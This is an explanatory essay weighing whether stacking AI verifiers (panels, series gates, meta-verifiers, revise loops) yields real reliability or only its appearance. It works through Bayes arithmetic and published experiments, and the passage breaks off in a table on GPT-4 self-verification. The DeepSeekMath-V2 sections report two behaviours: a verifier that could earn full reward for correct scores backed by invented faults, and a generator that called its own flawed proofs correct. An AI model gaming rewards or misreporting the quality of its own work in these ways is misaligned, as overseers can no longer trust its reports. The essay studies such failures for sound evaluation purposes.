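# Does Stacking Verifiers Make AI Systems Reliable, or Only Appear Verified?

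## What a stack of verifiers is and what reliability would mean

Language models write fluent text, code and proofs, but some of it is wrong. Developers rarely have the right answer to compare an output with, so they add a verifier, a component that accepts, rejects or scores an output before anyone relies on it. A verifier can be a second language model, a program, a test suite or a person. When one verifier seems too weak, developers often add more, forming a stack. People disagree about whether a stack makes accepted outputs more likely to be correct, partly because they count different things as a check.

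Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant in office software a question. A language model, the generator, searches the web and drafts an answer with citations. A second model checks whether the draft is clear and in the house style. A third judges whether the generator found enough sources, and a fourth compares the claims in the draft with the pages it cites. If all three checkers accept the draft, the user sees it with the label "verified". Each checker is a layer of the stack, but only the last tests the claims, and it tests them against pages the generator picked.

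Microsoft offers something close to this, called Critique, in the Researcher agent of its Copilot assistant. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes how one model plans, searches and drafts, and a second checks whether the draft uses reputable sources, is complete, and cites evidence for every key claim. On 100 research tasks graded by a third language model, Critique scored higher than the single-model version by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Microsoft tells users on its help page that the review makes the report "more reliable and easier to trust", but a review step can make a report easier to trust without making it more reliable, or more reliable without making it easier to trust.

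### Four ways to arrange verifiers

In a series stack, such as the research assistant above, an output reaches the user only if every layer accepts it. A single rejection stops a draft, even if the draft is correct and that layer is wrong. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, distinguishes a gate, which blocks outputs, from a reviewer, which only advises. Critique's reviewer rewrites the report but never rejects it, so it is not a gate in this sense.

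In a panel, several verifiers judge the same output, and a rule, usually a majority vote, combines their verdicts. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) proposes scaling up the number of verifiers as well as the number of candidate answers. The same verdicts can lead to different outcomes under different rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) ran a model verifier three times on each chain of reasoning and recorded whether all, most or at least one of the runs accepted it. A chain accepted in two of the three runs would pass a majority panel but fail a series stack, which requires every verdict to be an acceptance.

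A meta-verifier checks another verifier's findings rather than the original output. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a proof-checking system in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. Anthropic's Code Review does the same for software. Several agents search a proposed change for different classes of bug, and Anthropic says a further step then tests the candidates against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false alarms. A person still decides whether to approve the change, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

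In a check-and-revise loop, the verifier's objections go back to the generator, which revises and resubmits. This differs from simply trying again because each new draft responds to the objections to the last one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes such a loop in the mathematics agent Aletheia, which uses a generator, a verifier and a reviser.

One system can contain all four. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, and a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. In one experiment, they graded proofs by majority vote over eight runs of the verifier. For the hardest competition problems, they kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them using the reported faults, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 of its checks. Requiring a proof to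 pass every check is a series rule. The same model that wrote the proof also performed all 64 checks.

During training, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues addressed this with a meta-verifier, which checked whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores did not change. When Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling of proofs, they sent the meta-verifier only analyses that reported a fault. Used this way, a meta-verifier can reject a false alarm but cannot catch a fault the verifier missed, because it only checks the faults that were reported.

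### What a check can test

The word "check" covers at least four different tests, and a stack can be deep in one of them and have none of another.

A form check tests style, structure or format. In training, Shao and colleagues used a pure format rule that gave credit only if the verifier's response contained a fixed phrase and a boxed score. A response can meet that rule and still misjudge the proof completely.

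A sufficiency check tests whether there is enough material, or whether the output covers enough. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved material as sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A note that he lives in Paris is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A second note that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the material sufficient. A running system can use this definition because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The definition explicitly allows the material to contain a wrong answer, so the two notes would still be sufficient if Ali in fact lived in Lisbon.

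A support check tests whether a claim follows from the material given to the verifier. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives a clear example of a claim that fails this check. An AI-written report stated that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the authority's case page, but the timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

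A correctness check tests whether a claim is true, or whether the output does what the task required. A correct claim can still lack support. In the same benchmark, a report put the chip-design company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but the page it cited had never existed. Conversely, a report that faithfully repeats a mistaken source makes a supported but false claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between factuality (whether a claim is true) and attribution (whether the cited evidence entails it).

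A layer's name is a poor guide to what it tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored the citations in AI research reports on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and a third measure called Fact Check, which is a support check because it compares the claim with the cited page. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the citations passed Fact Check.

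Verifiers also differ in what their verdicts rest on. An external check depends on something other than a model's judgement, such as running code or looking up a record. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts verifiers by this distinction, and some are mixed. FacTool, for example, gathers evidence with search engines and a code interpreter, but a language model reasons over that evidence to reach the verdict. An external check can also be accurate without testing whether a claim is correct. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, the lookup checked only whether each cited record existed. Almost every citation led to a real record, but a model judge found that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. A small human spot-check flagged fewer, so the exact figure is uncertain.

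### Error rates, reliability and yield

Two rates describe how a verifier behaves. The true-accept rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A user who sees an accepted answer wants to know the reliability of accepted outputs, which is how often they are correct. Bayes' rule gives this figure from the two rates and how often the generator is right before any checking.

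Suppose the generator produces 1,000 drafts and half are correct. The verifier accepts all 500 correct drafts and 30% of the 500 wrong ones, which is 150. It has accepted 650 drafts, of which 500 are correct, and 500 divided by 650 is 76.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, *β* the true-accept rate and *α* the false-accept rate, then

reliability = *pβ* / (*pβ* + (1 − *p*)*α*).

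*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same rule in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the likelihood ratio, *β*/*α*. Here the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3.3 to 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, acceptance gives no information about correctness.

The share of accepted drafts that are correct depends heavily on how often the generator is right. With the same verifier, 96.8% of accepted drafts are correct if the generator is right 90% of the time, but only 27% are if it is right 10% of the time. A vendor's report that a verifier "catches 70% of errors" is therefore not enough to determine how far to trust an accepted answer. The source of the errors also matters. Using the same one-layer example, Han (2026) insists in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* on measuring the false-accept rate on the generator's own mistakes,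 since a verifier can do well on random errors and badly on the ones its generator tends to make.

A false-accept rate of 30% is realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of measured verifier errors, reports a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, had only 2.0% false positives but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. The table treats these figures as error rates and shows what each verifier would deliver if half the drafts were correct. The last row is a hypothetical style check that passes 90% of both correct and incorrect drafts.

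| Verifier | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Likelihood ratio | Reliability of accepted outputs | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 76.9% | 65.0% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 71.4% | 58.7% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30.4 | 96.8% | 31.4% |
| Style check | 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |

AceMath-7B-RM looks far better in the reliability column, but its test used synthetic corruptions as the wrong answers, which Han warns against.

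Yield, in the last column, is the share of outputs that get through. Aksu calls it coverage and separates it from reliability because a system can raise its reliability just by refusing more. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to verify the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the solutions designed to fool them, which would look excellent to an operator who checked only for bad work getting through, but they also accepted just 23.0% of the valid solutions.

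Low yield is often tolerable because the system can try again. If each attempt is a fresh draw, the verifier in the worked example accepts one of the first three drafts 95.7% of the time, against 65% for a single draft. The accepted answer is still correct only 76.9% of the time. Han remarks that rejecting correct answers in such a retry loop lowers throughput but not precision. That holds if the verifier also accepts few enough wrong drafts to make up for its strictness, but under Aksu's formula it does not hold in general. If the true-accept rate in the example falls to 50% while the false-accept rate stays at 30%, reliability drops to 62.5%, however many retries the system makes.

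### What a further layer would have to do

Suppose the developer of the research assistant has one layer, and 76.9% of accepted answers are correct. If the developer adds another layer, does that percentage rise, and by how much? Do users become more confident than the rise warrants?

The answers to the first two questions depend on how the new layer treats drafts that have already passed. If the new layer is the style check from the table, and it passes 90% of those drafts whether right or wrong, reliability stays at 76.9% and yield falls from 65% to 58.5%. Reliability also doesn't rise if the new layer carefully compares claims with sources but accepts every wrong draft the old layer accepted. It rises only if the new layer rejects a larger share of the surviving wrong drafts than of the surviving correct ones, as it would if the two layers erred independently.

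The last question is whether the label justifies the confidence it gives users. A user might think an answer is 77% likely to be right, then raise that estimate to 90% after learning that it has now passed two checks. If the second check was the style check, none of that 13-point increase is justified.

People disagree about whether stacking verifiers makes real systems reliable. Some argue that it does if each layer accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones and the layers' errors are independent, because enough layers will then make accepted outputs as reliable as anyone wants. Sceptics reply that models checking models produce mainly an appearance of reliability, because the layers miss the same errors and many of them never test whether the claims are true. Others hold that reliability comes from outside evidence, such as the result of running a program or a record that someone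 can look up, and that the number of models matters much less.

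## The case that stacking imperfect checks produces reliability

People who think stacking works can point to reliable systems that engineers have built from unreliable parts. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from components that sometimes fail. One way is to run several copies of an operation and take the majority result. If three copies fail independently, each 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, because at least two copies have to fail together.

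The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the result 1% of the time, the overall error rate is about 3.7%, still much better than the 10% for a single copy. If it reverses the result 30% of the time, the error rate is 31%, which is worse than using one copy. Aksu therefore describes von Neumann's work, and later theorems on fault-tolerant computing, as threshold results. If the components are good enough, redundancy and error correction can make the whole computation as reliable as anyone wants.

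The Marquis de Condorcet had published a similar theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose jurors decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, they err independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 64.8% of the time with three jurors, 75.3% with 11, and about 98% with 101. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A panel of verifiers voting on whether to accept a draft works the same way. The verifiers don't need to be very good, but they must be better than chance and err independently.

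### The rule for independent layers

In a series stack, a single rejection stops a draft, so the arithmetic differs from a jury's. For one layer, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the likelihood ratio, *β*/*α*. Suppose a second layer's errors are independent of the first's, meaning that among wrong drafts, and likewise among correct ones, knowing that the first layer accepted a draft doesn't help to predict whether the second will. A correct draft then passes both layers with probability *β*₁*β*₂, and a wrong draft with probability *α*₁*α*₂. By Bayes' rule, the odds after both acceptances are the original odds multiplied by both likelihood ratios.

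Aksu extends this to any number of layers and takes logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after *k* layers) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ln(*β*₁/*α*₁) + … + ln(*β*ₖ/*α*ₖ).

Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, to the log-odds that a draft is correct. The table continues the earlier example, in which 500 of 1,000 drafts are correct and each layer accepts all the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones.

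| Independent layers | Wrong drafts left, out of 500 | Odds of correctness | Log-odds | Reliability of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.20 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 11.1 to 1 | 2.41 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 37 to 1 | 3.61 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 412 to 1 | 6.02 | 99.8% |

Each layer removes 70% of the remaining wrong drafts, so six layers bring reliability above 99.9% and eight bring it above 99.99%. Making errors ten times rarer takes about two more layers, however rare they already are.

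The rule also works with much weaker verifiers, as long as their likelihood ratio is above 1. Real models seem to meet that condition even on difficult material. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to judge 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics, deliberately chosen to be hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.55. That was the lowest in the test, practically tied with two other models, and the highest was about 3. If half the proofs were valid and each had to pass 16 independent layers as weak as Claude Opus 4.8, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be valid, and 56% of the valid proofs would be accepted.

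A system that can generate new drafts can make up for losing the other 44% by using more computing. Aksu works through a case in which the generator is right 55% of the time and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five layers make accepted answers more than 99.9% reliable and take a few dozen model calls, including retries. A majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 of them to guarantee the same reliability, because an answer that is right 55% of the time carries so little information. Aksu concludes that developers should often put their effort into the checker rather than the generator.

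The table depends on each layer contributing new evidence. Aksu proves that if every layer judges the same evidence, no number of layers can beat the best possible single judgement of it. Han shows that even partly correlated errors make reliability rise more slowly than in the table. No real system has reproduced the table exactly, but advocates of stacking can cite four systems in which combining weak judgements measurably improved outputs.

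### A million steps without an error

Small error rates do the most damage in long tasks. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time will, on average, make its first mistake after about 100 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to test whether voting could fix this. The player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a halfway point and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

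The system, called MAKER, asks a model for only one move at a time. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, includes a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and keeps asking until one answer has at least three more votes than any other. It then passes the position from the winning answer to the next call.

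Meyerson and colleagues' formula for this voting rule follows the same arithmetic as a stack of layers. If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the odds that the winner is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, where *k* is the required lead. Each extra vote of lead adds the same amount to the log-odds. Suppose the model makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, roughly the rate they found for shorter replies. A lead of two cuts this to about one in a million, which gives only a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without error. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

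MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The first three votes settled most steps, although one step took 18 rounds. In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, two separate runs of the model never made a mistake on the same step, as the formula requires. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but this happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed very long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such replies removed some of these shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so in this setting checking only a reply's form gave some information about whether it was correct.

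Critics can fairly say that the puzzle was too easy, because its rules are fixed, every step has one right answer, the prompt contained the strategy, and a short conventional program can solve it. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing whether models can carry out a known plan over a very long run, and that breaking the task into tiny steps is the point of the method. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also had to work out how to split the task. But they assume that the right answer is likely at each step and that no wrong answer is more likely, and they leave open which important tasks can be split this way. A research assistant that has to decide whether a company's accounts are misleading has no list of legal moves, and if most of its replies make the same mistake, voting will select the wrong answer.

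### Many verifiers, each for one aspect

*Multi-Agent Verification* uses separate verifiers, unlike MAKER, where the replies themselves are the votes. For each question, a generator produced 16 answers, a set of verifiers approved or rejected each one, and the system returned the answer with the most approvals. Each verifier checked one aspect, such as mathematical correctness or factuality, using one method, such as going through the answer step by step or rephrasing it. The pool's 20 verifiers were all either Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o mini with different prompts. The researchers chose a subset for each subject by testing combinations on separate validation questions.

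An example from the paper shows how some verifiers can catch mistakes that others miss. Five verifiers judged a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. One approved it without working through the steps. Another, assigned to check unit conversions, approved it because the problem had no units to convert. The other three worked through the solution and found the mistake.

On a sample of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o was right 68.3% of the time with a single answer and 76.3% of the time when the verifiers chose among 16. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 64.7% to 72.7%. Picking one of the 16 at random would do no better than a single attempt, so these gains came entirely from the verifiers' choices, even though the verifiers were weaker models than the generators. The method also beat taking the most common of the 16 answers in 25 of 32 comparisons across eight generators and four tests.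 On a programming test, however, GPT-4o's score fell from 94% to 92%.

The advantage grew when there were more answers to choose from. When Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 256 answers to each mathematics problem, the verifiers' choice was right 69% of the time, up from 52.7% for a single answer. Accuracy levelled off at about 61% when the choice was the most common answer or the one a single trained scoring model rated highest.

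It is less clear that the variety of verifiers caused the improvement. The researchers replaced the varied panel with repeated queries to its single best member and tested both on four generators. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the varied panel raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over a single answer, and the repeated verifier raised it by 3.5 points, so most of the benefit came from asking one decent verifier several times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the varied panel did better for three generators, but the repeated verifier did better for Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 55% to 49%. That test had only 100 questions, so each question accounts for one percentage point.

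*Multi-Agent Verification* acknowledges that 20 prompts for two models make a narrow pool, and expects better-designed verifiers to do more. Its results also show that varying the prompts alone helped. When GPT-4o mini acted as both generator and every verifier, its score on the mathematics problems rose from 69% to 76%. This is good evidence that repeated checking improves the choice among answers, but weaker evidence for the table above, because the system always returns its best candidate and never rejects a question. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's best candidate was still wrong almost a quarter of the time.

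### Weighting verifiers without many labels

A simple vote counts a poor verifier's verdict as much as a good one's. The rule for independent layers suggests that it is better to weight each verdict by how much it should change the odds. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds when it accepts. One that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones adds only 0.18, so it would take acceptances from eight such verifiers to outweigh one from the better verifier. But estimating these rates normally requires a large set of answers that people have already marked as right or wrong.

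*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) estimates the rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that the verifiers err independently once the correctness of an answer is fixed. If so, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only if both can tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some degree, and the amount of agreement shows how well they do so.

A simplified example shows how to calculate verifiers' accuracy without marking any answers. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each of three verifiers is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. The first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Subtracting each pair's rate of disagreement from its rate of agreement gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Under the independence assumption, each of these numbers is the product of the two verifiers' scores, where a score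 is a verifier's accuracy minus its error rate. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives 0.64, the square of the first verifier's score. If that verifier is better than chance, its score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for the second verifier and 60% for the third.

Weaver applies a more general version of this to more than 30 open models, some trained to score answers and others prompted to judge them. It converts every score into a yes or a no, using a labelled 1% of the data to choose the cut-off points, and drops verifiers that give the same verdict too often to be useful. It then combines the weighted verdicts into a probability that each candidate answer is correct.

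Saad-Falcon and colleagues had the model Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times. Its first answer was right 42.9% of the time and its most common answer 45.5%, while Weaver, their ensemble of verifiers, reached 72.1%. The individual verifiers were right only 43% to 62% of the time, but when at least 20 of them agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly. Averaged over all its benchmarks, Weaver scored 87.7%, one point above OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The researchers then trained one small model to imitate the ensemble, and it kept up to 98.7% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computing.

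The weak point is the independence assumption. If several verifiers share a mistaken belief, they will often agree, and Weaver will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give them more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues respond that many weak verifiers rarely agree on the same wrong answer, and the 91% figure partly supports this. But 9% of the decisions with broad agreement were still wrong, and neither the votes nor the weights would mark those cases as doubtful.

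They also measure success partly by how close Weaver comes to a perfect selector, which would be right whenever at least one of the 100 answers was right. On GPQA Diamond, that ceiling was 82.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 95.2% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even though the small model's most common answer was right only 30.7% of the time. The questions are multiple choice, so a model with scattered answers will eventually hit the right option. The ceiling includes these lucky guesses, so the distance to it is a poor measure of how much verification could still achieve. The rise from 45.5% to 72.1% doesn't have this problem.

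### Checking the verifier's objections

All three systems so far count verdicts as votes and ignore the reasons behind them. Reasons matter more when a generator has to revise its work in response to them. Shao and colleagues encountered this issue when they trained the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing model. They originally rewarded the verifier with 1 minus the distance between its score for a proof and a mathematician's score, provided that its response was in the right format.

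Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because its induction step fails. One analysis identifies the failed step, and another cites a sign error that doesn't exist. Both give the proof 0 and receive the full reward, so training doesn't favor the analysis that found the real error.

To close this gap, mathematicians also graded some of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if every alleged fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis with sound objections can earn 1 if its score and wording are also right. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the analysis with the imaginary sign error now earns nothing, although its score is still perfect.

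The two parts of the reward cover different mistakes. An analysis that reports no faults automatically passes the meta-verifier, even if the proof is full of them. But its score for such a proof will be too high, and the gap between that score and the mathematicians' score will reduce the reward. Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train the generator, which had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They had it assess each proof after writing it, and 24% of its reward depended on whether that assessment gave an accurate score for sound reasons.

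The meta-verifier did not change the accuracy of the proof scores, so on that evidence it made accepted proofs no more reliable. This is the main objection to counting it as a success for stacking. The best reply is that it helps other parts of the system. Checking alleged faults matters because a generator that revises a proof to fix an imaginary fault wastes the attempt and may spoil a sound argument. Meta-verification also let the system label new proofs without people. For each proof, the system ran many analyses, had the meta-verifier vote on any alleged faults, and gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced the mathematicians' scores entirely, and quality checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgement.

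Shao and colleagues gave the finished system a large amount of computing to check and revise its proofs repeatedly. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Expert mathematicians, rather than the system itself, graded the proofs. However, Shao and colleagues did not test a model trained without the meta-verifier on the same contests, so it is impossible to say how much the meta-verifier contributed to these results.

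Kong and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind with their own proof verifier. It rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 72.1% when they also rewarded it for sound reasons. With the added reward, it also accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. This suggests that a meta-verifier can improve verdicts, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than DeepSeek's because it could compare each analysis with an expert's.

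Kong and colleagues tested a series stack by running their further-trained verifier eight times and accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. The false-accept rate fell from 23% to 15%, while the true-accept rate fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If half the proofs were valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid would rise from 78% to 84%. If the eight runs had erred independently, the false-accept rate would have fallen below 0.001%.

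## The case that models checking models produces only an appearance

Eight runs of Kong and colleagues' verifier let through far more invalid proofs than eight independent layers would have. Sceptics of stacking don't find this surprising, because the same model read the same proof each time, so the later runs could add little to the first. The sceptics think much the same happens, less visibly, whenever one language model checks another's work, and that the user mistakes a second opinion for verification.

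Suppose the research assistant drafts an answer with five citations, and a second model reads the draft and accepts it. The second model may have misread a page, accepted a citation that the assistant invented, or accepted a false claim because both models learned the same mistake in training. The user cannot tell these cases from a sound check, because the label is the same. Sceptics object to counting a model's agreement as confirmation, though they grant that models are useful for comparing texts and spotting contradictions, especially when there is too much material for a person to read.

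### Buying a second copy of the newspaper

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an older version of this objection in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953. Someone is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing the timetable page. The picture comes from the same memory that is in doubt, so it confirms nothing unless the picture itself can be tested. Wittgenstein compares this to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its contents are true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle behind both examples, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

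Applied to a model that checks another model's draft, the argument runs as follows.

1. The verifier sees the question, the draft and the sources that the generator chose, and nothing else.
2. It learned about the world from much the same text as the generator, so it brings no evidence of its own.
3. Its verdict therefore rests on evidence that the generator already had.
4. Agreement based on the same evidence cannot make the draft more likely to be true than that evidence already made it.

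If this is right, a draft with ten acceptances deserves no more confidence than a draft with none.

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to support the argument. Let *C* stand for whether the draft is correct, *E* for the evidence the verifiers have, and *V*₁ to *V*ₙ for their verdicts. The quantity *I*(*C*; *E*) measures how much learning *E* reduces uncertainty about *C*. If the verdicts depend on *C* only through *E*, then

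*I*(*C*; *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) ≤ *I*(*C*; *E*),

however many verifiers there are. Aksu's result about layers that judge the same evidence makes a similar point.

The premise about shared training is open to doubt, because a second model from another company may contain information that the first lacks, and that information is new evidence. How often this happens depends on how much the two models' errors overlap, which has to be measured. The argument also has a problem when the verifier has no information that the generator lacks.

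### Computation without new evidence

The inequality compares the verdicts with everything the evidence implies, which nobody works out in full. Suppose a model claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without consulting any record. The multiplication adds no information in the inequality's sense, since 8,051 already determines its factors, but it settles the matter for a person who had not done it. It also takes much less work than finding the factors, which by simple trial means dividing by 22 smaller primes before reaching 83.

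Similarly, if a newspaper prints a column of figures with the wrong total, Wittgenstein's reader can find the mistake by adding up the figures in a single copy.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on how much the observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create information, which the data processing inequality rules out for information in the usual sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what a learner with limited computing power can get out of data. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) recounts how an eminent physicist demanded to know how information could increase in a computation when the standard theory forbids it. Its answer is that the increase is relative to whoever observes or uses the computation. Someone who asks a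 research assistant a question has limited time, so a verifier that does a calculation they haven't done can give them new information.

This reply applies to tasks where the verifier can determine the answer from the material it is given. For example, it can add up figures, or check whether a plan breaks a rule, whether each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones, or whether a cited page supports a claim.

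A verifier can't work out an obscure fact the way it can work out a multiplication. Suppose the draft gives the year in which a village bridge opened, and cites no source. The year can't be derived from the question, so if the verifier retains no trace of the date from its training, further reasoning won't produce one. Asking the generator several times may reveal that it is guessing, if it gives a different year each time, but it may also repeat the same wrong year.

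A check can miss errors even when the problem contains everything needed to solve it. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gave school mathematics problems to LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that is weak by current standards, and used algebra software to check every equation it wrote. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3, subtracted 4 and doubled the result to get $82, and all four equations are true. Hegde found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong solutions, so a verifier that checked only the arithmetic would have passed them. To catch these errors, a verifier would have to check whether the equations fit the problem, and a model that misread the problem once may well misread it again.

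Hegde also tried a check that converts the written solution into a short program, changes one number in the problem and asks the same model to solve the altered version. The solution passes if the program and the model give the same new answer. Among the problems where Hegde could apply this check, 31.6% of all solutions were correct, compared with 60.6% of those that passed. Passing therefore multiplied the odds of correctness by about 3.3, although the check used no second model, record or answer key. It also rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions. The result still counts against the strict version of the sceptics' argument, which implies that this multiplier, the likelihood ratio, should have been 1.

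### GPT-4 checks its own answers

The first careful experiments on self-checking mostly favoured the sceptics. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 95.5% to 89% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82% to 80% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and from 49% to 43% on questions that required combining several facts from memory. The GPT-4 samples had only 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller drops could be chance. But GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on the full set of common-sense questions after a single round.

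Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the school mathematics problems. Without it, a model could change a right answer to a wrong one, and GPT-3.5 did this more often than it corrected a wrong answer. The wording of the request also mattered. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain why, its accuracy on the same problems fell only from 91.5% to 91%.

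*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a conventional program can check exactly. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with its terms disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again with its own criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, an exact checker judged the solutions instead and told GPT-4 only whether each one was right.

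The first three columns of figures show the share of 100 problems that each method solved. The next two show how GPT-4 judged a larger set of proposed solutions, and the last shows the ratio of those two columns.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Exact checker | GPT-4's true-accept rate | GPT-4's false-accept rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79.3% | 10.4% | 7.6 |
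| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 0.6 |
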